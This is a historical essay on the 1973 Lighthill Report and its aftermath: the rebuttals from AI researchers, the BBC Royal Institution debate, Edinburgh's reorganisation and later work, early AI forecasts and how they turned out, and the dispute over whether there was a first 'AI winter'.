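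Sutherland had a more concrete reason for building robots. A programmer who types in a description of a scene has already done much of the work of seeing it. Researchers didn't learn how messy real images are until they made machines process them directly. For example, a camera picture may not show a line where two surfaces of an object meet. A program given the possible solid shapes can infer that an edge is probably there and search that part of the picture again for faint signs of it.

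Lighthill's categories were also hard to apply because they depended on a researcher's purpose, so the same machine could belong to category A or category B. He praised a new £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly as a promising direction for category A. Michie's group was also working on robot assembly. Rutovitz, a correspondent, later offered a planned vehicle for exploring Mars as a practical example of category B, but Lighthill had placed space exploration in category A.

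Agar found that Lighthill's map closely resembles one of Michie's. In a 1964 survey of computing research for the SRC, Michie drew a dumbbell with advanced computer science and automation at one end, computer-based research on the nervous system at the other, and a question mark on the bridge between them. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his scheme from this drawing, directly or indirectly. Michie had placed machine intelligence at the automation end, near the bridge, and treated the bridge as a channel of communication. Lighthill put most of what Michie regarded as the central subject on the bridge, and then asked whether the work there was worth funding.

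Needham largely agreed with Lighthill. He joked that there was room between the study of intelligent behaviour and useful automation only because one could make machines do "complicated and useless things". But he identified the central question, whether any general principles govern the use of heuristics. If there are none, each success with chess or chemistry is isolated. Needham thought there were few such principles to find, but he gave one example, the theorem of Hart, Nilsson and Raphael about the A* search algorithm.

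He also considered "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities. He thought it would be disastrous to give everything under that name special access to money, and equally disastrous to refuse to support any of it. So although he agreed with Lighthill, he was not recommending an end to AI funding.

### Heuristics and the credit for programming ideas

McCarthy and Sutherland both replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. Researchers usually reduced it with heuristics. A program with ten choices at each of twelve steps has a trillion possible paths to search. A heuristic that keeps only the two most promising choices at each step reduces these to 4,096, but it may discard the solution. McCarthy complained that Lighthill used "heuristic" in a non-standard way, to mean the human knowledge in a program.

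Sutherland did not think it mattered that the knowledge came from people. Researchers still had to discover how to express it and how to make a program use it at the right moment. His example was MICROPLANNER, the version of PLANNER that Winograd used. A program in this language compares its current data and goal with stored patterns describing what each procedure can do. It calls the procedure that fits best, and if this fails, it goes back and tries another. A newer language, CONNIVER, made it easier for a program to use the reason for the failure when choosing the next procedure. This method of organising procedures could apply to many subjects, even if the procedures themselves applied to only one.

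Sutherland conceded that nobody could yet see how to make programs invent their own heuristics. So Lighthill had given a good account of what programs had achieved so far, but he had not proved that they could go no further. Sutherland called Lighthill's doubts about large bodies of knowledge almost "an act of faith".

McCarthy thought Lighthill had made a factual mistake about chess programs by assuming, as early programmers had, that the scoring formula mattered most. Experiments showed that programs usually lost because they failed to examine the right line of play. Newer programs often had simpler formulas and more careful methods for choosing which moves to explore. People devised those methods too, so the correction does not show that the computer was intelligent, but it supports McCarthy's view that experiments with games can teach researchers about problem solving. McCarthy had bet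 £250 that programs would play better than experienced amateurs by 1978.

Lighthill also compared AI with an automatic landing system for aircraft, built with ordinary control engineering. The licensing authority had demanded evidence that the system would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy answered that it had radio signals to guide it and a straight, clear runway. He said that landing on an unmarked dirt strip, which might have cows or potholes on it, would need AI. He had no system that could do this, but the example shows that conventional engineering had succeeded by making the problem easier.

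Sutherland and Michie also defended AI by pointing to its contributions to programming. Michie listed techniques for handling lists, features of the language ALGOL 60 that came from McCarthy's LISP, and Edinburgh's own POP-2. Needham replied that many of the ideas were older or had also come from elsewhere. One supposedly recent insight was that a program cannot finish with grammar before considering meaning. Needham had met this idea sixteen years earlier, in work on language and computers, and it was not new then. McCarthy partly agreed. He wrote that most ideas that had spread from AI to other fields were not specific to AI, though he made an exception for DENDRAL. Spin-offs were therefore a weak argument for AI as a separate science, even if AI laboratories had done much to develop them.

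McCarthy's review ends with criticisms of his own field. Too many researchers, he wrote, made a computer do something new and then published the result without explaining what they had learned from it. He called this the "look ma, no hands" disease. Others worked only on theories they could already express in mathematics. Some had invented general schemes for intelligence and published predictions based on them, and both the schemes and the predictions failed. He judged AI "only moderately successful" so far. This is close to Lighthill's view of the results, but McCarthy blamed the difficulty of the subject and some poor research habits, and maintained that there was a subject to study.

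### The two replies from Edinburgh

Longuet-Higgins accepted Lighthill's criticisms of AI as technology, including his doubts about robots. His main objection was that Lighthill gave too much weight to the brain's hardware. Understanding a computer requires knowing its programs as well as its circuits, and Longuet-Higgins thought the same was true of people. He expected the most valuable work to come from programs that expressed theories of language, vision and other mental abilities. A theory has to be precise to be written as a program, and running the program shows the theory's defects.

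He proposed the name "cognitive science" for the mathematics, linguistics, psychology and physiology that such work would enrich, and Bushell credits him with coining the term. He also had some sympathy for Sutherland's basic research, because playing chess and reading an aunt's handwriting both seemed to need the same rapid use of wide knowledge. But he ridiculed the SRC panel's case for machine intelligence. The panel had grouped several topics under that name because none seemed to require the study of human thought, and he wrote that analytical chemistry could qualify by the same test. A few pages later, Michie cited the same panel's recommendation to support his own case.

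Michie questioned how Lighthill had gathered his evidence. He said Lighthill had not consulted McCarthy, Marvin Minsky of MIT or other leading Americans, and had listed them in his acknowledgements only because he had read their work. Agar's archival evidence is consistent with this, since the people he names from Lighthill's list of outside contacts all worked in Britain. The hand-eye robot was already running when Lighthill visited Edinburgh, and Michie also complained that Lighthill had not asked to see the robotics work.

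Sutherland defended basic AI but thought that much British work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. He also thought that Edinburgh's postgraduate course, the only one in the country, had too much conventional mathematics and logic. Michie said this deserved a vigorous challenge, but felt that he, as founder of the oldest British group, should not be the one to make it. He referred readers to a favourable assessment by Nilsson. Sutherland's complaint about logic was perhaps unlucky, because Meltzer's unit had done some of Edinburgh's most lasting work in that field.

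Michie and Sutherland agreed that British researchers needed a PDP-10, the American computer that most of their counterparts in the United States used. They wanted it chiefly for its software. Without a compatible machine, a British group could not easily run American programs, and visitors from America could not continue their work. Michie called it embarrassing to depend on an import. He proposed to use the machine while developing comparable software for British computers, with the full project under way by about 1977. Sutherland advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million at once, because there were too few good researchers to use it. He preferred to send young scientists to America, bring some Americans over and support capable individuals for five to seven years.

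Sutherland and Michie disagreed about who should fund AI research. Sutherland suggested a single panel, reporting to the SRC's Science Board, for basic AI, formal linguistics and the psychology of thought and language. Michie wanted the Engineering Board to fund work close to automation and the Science Board to fund work close to psychology. Michie's plan was closer to Lighthill's position than Sutherland's was, because it divided AI between automation and psychology.

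### The debate at the Royal Institution

Lighthill then debated Michie, Gregory and McCarthy on television, in an episode of the BBC series *Controversy* chaired by the chemist George Porter. AIAI's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (2017) dates the episode to June 1973. Cole (2017) describes the series as one in which a scientist defended a disputed thesis against a panel of opponents and then took questions from an audience.

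In its announcement, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, the BBC contrasted Lighthill's thesis with predictions that robots would compete with people over a wide range of activities by 2000. This thesis was easier to defend on television than the report's full argument, because viewers could reject those predictions without deciding whether AI had general principles to discover or which British projects deserved money.

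McCarthy planned to make the debate about those principles. In his notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), he wrote that he could refute Lighthill by showing that there were real questions about "intellectual mechanisms" and that experiments could help answer them. His examples included learning, representing information and searching a tree of possibilities. He defended chess as a simple subject for experiments, like the fruit fly in genetics, and asked whether Lighthill would want geneticists to work on elephants. Lighthill had suggested in his report that men might build robots to compensate for being unable to bear children. McCarthy wrote that it might be more useful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist judge AI.

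The notes also include a section on legitimate complaints against the field. McCarthy conceded that most experimenters did not try to contribute to a theory, and that the public could reasonably object to this use of its money. He thought British AI was no worse than AI elsewhere in this respect and was doing well considering its weak computers.

After seeing the recording, McCarthy (1974) told the producer, Dominic Flessati, that the editing was fair and represented what the speakers had said. His one "minor grumble" was that the BBC had cut a remark by Lighthill but kept McCarthy's retort to it. Lighthill had said at the Royal Institution that hydrodynamics, his own subject, was also to some extent played out, and McCarthy had replied that he did not identify the field of AI with his own career. McCarthy regretted the cut because scientists who knew more about physics than about AI could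 have used the remark to judge how much of Lighthill's pessimism was peculiar to AI.

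## After the report: reorganisation, forecasts and the dispute over an AI winter

The School of Artificial Intelligence had not ended the quarrels among Edinburgh's senior staff, so the University Court, the university's governing body, appointed a committee chaired by the physicist Norman Feather to review the subject. According to Howe, the committee consulted widely inside and outside the university and reported in 1974. It recommended that Edinburgh keep its AI research but organise it differently.

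### One department, and a separate unit for Michie

The university scrapped the School and created a single Department of Artificial Intelligence. Meltzer became its first head and Howe succeeded him in 1977. Michie got a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit. Longuet-Higgins resigned and moved to Sussex, the other main British centre of AI, where he worked on computer vision. Bushell thinks Longuet-Higgins's refusal to defend the Edinburgh work against Lighthill probably hastened the move. The move is poor evidence of a funding cut, because he held a Royal Society research professorship from 1968 until he retired in 1988.

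The new department also began teaching undergraduates. It launched a course in computational modelling in 1974, an introductory course in 1978 and a joint degree with linguistics in 1982. This addressed an old grievance among other Edinburgh departments. Agar quotes James Fleck, who studied how AI became an established field, on their hostility. Their staff had heavy teaching loads and resented a well-publicised group that did mostly research.

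### How much support AI lost

The SRC's cuts are harder to establish. Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly", and Howe describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics that lasted a decade. Neither they nor Haigh give figures for SRC grants before and after 1973. Without such figures, the common claim that the government ended support for AI at most British universities is unproven. It also implies that there were many large programmes to close, when Edinburgh and Sussex were the only two main centres.

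Staff numbers are the most useful measure of the decline. Howe's department had four academic staff when new government money arrived in 1983. Gregory remembered some 60 academics in the late 1960s, but he was probably including researchers on temporary grants. Some of the apparent decline also came from reorganisation, since Michie's unit was now separate and Burstall and Plotkin had moved to computer science in 1979. Even so, four was very few for what had been the main British centre.

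In *Lighthill 17 years on*, an exchange from 1990, the former civil servant Martin Lam suggested how the report could have done harm without any formal decision to cut funding. He had sat on a government research board and on a jury at about the same time, and found that on both, members who were unsure of a case kept quiet and were grateful to anyone who offered a strong opinion, such as "That policeman was a liar". Lam thought Lighthill's reputation for being against AI had the same effect on funding committees as a strong opinion, especially on people who had not read the report. Those who had read it would have known that he supported work on automation and on the brain. This is an analogy from one man's experience, but it would explain why there is no obvious single decision behind the harm.

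### Work that continued

Robot research continued at Edinburgh after the report. National Museums Scotland, which has Freddy II in its collection, dates the robot's development to 1973–76, and the University of Edinburgh dates the end of the Freddy project to 1981. In the team's robot language, RAPT, a programmer states how parts should fit together, such as which faces should touch, and the computer works out the positions.

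Austin Tate's planning program, Nonlin, left the steps of a plan unordered until it found that one would interfere with another. Alan Bundy worked on programs that solve mathematical problems by reasoning about which kind of step to try next, a direct way to limit the combinatorial explosion. David Warren designed Edinburgh Prolog, an efficient version of the logic programming language. It ran on a DECsystem-10, a computer of the PDP-10 family that Michie and Sutherland had asked for in 1973.

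Howe's group worked with schoolchildren, using the programming language Logo and the Edinburgh Turtle, a small motorised cart that traced its path as it moved. A firm licensed to make the Turtle sold more than 1,000 to British schools from 1981. Lighthill had dismissed AI in education as "singularly untimely and unpromising", but he meant machines that would generate lessons in ordinary English from a store of knowledge. In Howe's project the children gave the instructions in Logo, so the computer did not need to understand English.

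Michie's unit studied chess endgames, which are small enough for a computer to work out exactly but hard enough to trouble experts. In the late 1970s Michie set the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan a problem about positions with a king and rook against a king and knight. A program had to learn from examples whether the side with the knight would lose within a given number of moves. Quinlan responded with ID3, which builds a tree of questions, choosing at each point the one that best separates the examples. Given four lost and four safe positions, ID3 would choose a question that separates the lost positions from the safe ones over a question that leaves two of each on both sides.

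The trees could classify positions correctly and still make no sense to a chess master. Michie insisted that people should be able to understand rules made by a machine, and Alen Shapiro, who worked with him, got closer to this by splitting the endgame into smaller problems that a chess player would recognise. Michie's concern was older than ID3. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) described a meeting at Lake Como in June 1972 about computer networks running a city's telephones, traffic, police and banks. The participants feared that people would come to depend on systems nobody could fully understand or control. Their suggestions included auditing programs and writing other programs to explain them.

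### The reassessment of 1982 and the return of money

In October 1982 Roger Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer wrote a new review, *Artificial Intelligence research in the UK*. Although Needham had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, the review recommended, among other things, strengthening Edinburgh with a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities".

Lighthill sent his letter about Michie moving to the sidelines the following month, to John Kingman, the research council's chairman. Agar reports that Lighthill also wrote that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" and suggested that Kingman ask the university's principal to confirm this. Warren's and Bundy's results support him to some extent, but the department was not flourishing in every respect, because it needed the upgrade that Needham and Swinnerton-Dyer had just recommended. Lighthill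 also complained about people who wanted AI to "dabble in the neurosciences" at the expense of British industry.

Government money came in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, which funded joint information technology projects between companies and universities. Howe attributes the change of mood to practical successes, especially expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Lam gives more credit to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large national programme that alarmed Western governments in the early 1980s. The Japanese had based it on logic programming, and Howe writes that Edinburgh Prolog strongly influenced them. If both are right, work done at Edinburgh while funding was scarce contributed to the foreign competition that led the British government to fund AI again.

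Howe's department grew from four academic staff to fifteen. In July 1983 he launched the Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute, a non-profit body that helped companies use AI. Over its first decade it employed about twenty technical staff and had a turnover of just under £1 million a year. An official reviewer estimated that Alvey had added 150 to 200 professional staff to academic AI in Britain. Lam was less impressed, because he wanted to see finished applications rather than more people able to do the work.

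Michie accepted early retirement from Edinburgh in 1982. In June 1983, he and two colleagues founded the Turing Institute, which grew out of his research unit and settled in Glasgow with support from the Scottish Development Agency. It sold training and research to companies and continued the work on learning rules from examples. One set of learned rules improved the efficiency of a nuclear power plant. Another project used examples from a NASA simulator to produce rules for landing the Space Shuttle, though Lighthill had given automatic landing as an example of a task that ordinary control engineering did better. The institute had financial difficulties from 1989 and closed in 1994.

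### What AI researchers had predicted

In his report, Lighthill complained of "wild predictions". He had letters from unnamed scientists who thought an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, or who expected machines to exceed human intelligence by 2000. Some published predictions were as bold. Haigh quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do every human job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* describes one source of this confidence, a belief that all intelligent behaviour rests on a few great principles and that studying chess was as good a way as any to find them.

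A 1972 poll is a better guide to ordinary opinion than Lighthill's letters. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI were asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Michie published the answers as a graph in February 1973. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* interprets the graph as showing a roughly even split between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, with almost nobody expecting success sooner. The scientists were also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

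In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) puts the median answer at fifty years, or 2022, and notes that this was further off than the median in almost all later surveys. The answer options were coarse, so someone who expected to wait 35 years may have had to pick fifty. Grace also counts 63 respondents where Michie has 67, perhaps because a few people skipped the question. Neither issue changes the main finding that about two thirds of those polled did not expect human-level machines in the twentieth century, so most of them agreed with Lighthill on timing.

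Michie's own forecast in the same article was more hopeful. He listed seven abilities that a basic thinking machine would need, including making plans, recovering from mistakes, coping with messy surroundings and learning from past failures, and thought that primitive machines with all seven were "not very far off". He gave the software that guided Apollo to the Moon a significant mark for only one of the seven, because its makers had prepared a routine for every likely situation. A trip to the tobacconist would be much harder, since the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. No robot could have made that trip even in 2000, so his forecast was too optimistic.

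The best-known forecast from the period was a bet made in 1968, when David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, bet McCarthy and Michie £250 each that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Others joined in, and the total reached £1,250. In 1978 Levy beat Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University in the United States, by 3½ points to 1½. McCarthy and Michie lost the bet, but their forecast was closer than the result suggests. The program won one game and drew another against an international master, six years after Lighthill had rated the best programs as equal to a county club player. A later program, Deep Thought, beat Levy 4–0 in 1989.

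### How Lighthill's forecasts turned out

Lighthill refused to forecast beyond the end of the century, so 2000 is the fairest date to judge him. Lam had already checked many of his judgements in 1990.

| Ability | Lighthill's view in 1972 | Lam's finding in 1990 | Position in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading print | Good progress, but surprisingly difficult | Products on sale, with some errors to correct | Routine |
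| Reading handwriting | "Completely out of reach" | Mostly still so, except for signatures and clearly written Japanese | Machines read many cheques and postal addresses |
| Recognising ordinary speech | Large sums "wholly wasted" | Prototypes with about 2,000 words | Dictation software on sale |
| Translation | Poor commercial prospects | Several products on sale, all needing an editor | Free rough translation on the web |
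| Chess | Masters win easily | Special processors search very deeply | A computer had beaten the world champion |
| General-purpose programs | None before 2000 | Success only in narrow fields | Still none |

Lighthill's forecast about general-purpose programs, the most important in the table, was correct. He was too pessimistic about translation, but Lam found that Systran, the system the European Commission used, owed little to AI and relied on ever larger dictionaries. It once translated "satellite channel" into French as "Manche de satellite", using the French name for the English Channel.

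Lighthill was even further off about speech recognition. He wrote that programs that learned from one speaker after another were feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Dictation software of the late 1990s used statistics learned from many speakers and had vocabularies of tens of thousands of words.

The chess result supports both sides. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined enormous speed with a scoring formula that people had largely devised. Lighthill had described chess programs in this way, but he had given no hint that the method could work so well. Lam similarly thought that Lighthill had underestimated short cuts around the combinatorial explosion. Expert systems such as XCON, which configured computer orders, used thousands of human rules to avoid most of the search. But XCON succeeded in one narrow job, as Lighthill would also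 have predicted.

Lighthill had also expected AI to split into separate subjects. In 1986 a magazine published an interview with him titled "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast". But by then American researchers had founded a national association for AI, and Edinburgh had a department with AI in its name. Lam thought Lighthill was less right about the split than about other matters, because the branches of AI had enough in common to be worth studying together.

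By late 2026, one general-purpose model can read handwriting, transcribe speech, translate dozens of languages and write computer programs, and a chess program on a phone can beat any human player. These abilities do not count against forecasts that stopped at 2000. General-purpose models get most of their knowledge by training on huge quantities of text, which weakens Lighthill's argument that the combinatorial explosion was an obstacle to any system that organises a large body of knowledge for itself.

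### Whether there was a first AI winter

In the usual story, British support for AI collapsed because of the report, funders in other countries lost faith, and the field went through a first "AI winter" from about 1974 to 1980. Nobody called it that at the time. Haigh's later column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, traces the phrase to a 1984 conference panel, where Drew McDermott of Yale described a possible collapse of AI funding that some people were calling the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. Howe and others later applied the phrase to the 1970s.

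Haigh denies that the first winter happened. His main evidence is the growth of SIGART, the AI interest group of the US-based Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership of the ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s.

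Haigh attributes the changes in American funding to causes other than the Lighthill report. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence on universities, barred the defence research agency ARPA from paying for work with no direct military use. ARPA had been the main sponsor of the big AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford, and the rule affected all the research it supported. Money for machine translation had already dried up after a critical American report in 1966. Haigh accepts that the leading laboratories may have suffered, and suggests that the story of a general AI winter comes from memoirs their members later wrote.

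This is a strong argument against a worldwide collapse, but the membership figures are weak evidence about Britain. SIGART membership showed an interest in AI, and a researcher could keep it after losing a grant. There were also too few British members to affect the total much. Even if SIGART had had 100 British members in 1973 and all of them had left, the 1978 figure would still have been well over twice the 1973 one. Evidence about Britain has to come from Britain. Howe and Lam, who disagree about much else, both describe about a decade in which AI had a bad name there. Howe worked in the field and Lam was a former official, so they probably did not just copy each other. Their accounts support a real loss of standing in Britain, though its size in money is unknown. Edinburgh continued to produce important work during this period.

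Haigh reserves the word "winter" for what followed the expert systems boom. Companies found that programs meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain them. The computer maker DEC, whose XCON system was the most famous success, had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems by 1989. Startups failed, the American military cut back its programme, and published discussion of AI declined for two decades.

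Writers still use the Edinburgh episode in arguments about hype. Bushell's article of December 2025 begins with the debate over whether present-day AI is a real advance or a financial bubble, and offers the Lighthill Report as evidence that the worry is not new. The doubts are similar, but in 1973 a single public council was deciding how to divide a research budget, and no investors' savings were at risk. Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist who has interviewed several of the Edinburgh researchers, objects to the language of AI "summers" and "winters". Archives of IT has a transcript of a talk in which Galanos introduced a paper called *To have done with AI and Internet Summer/Winter Narratives*.
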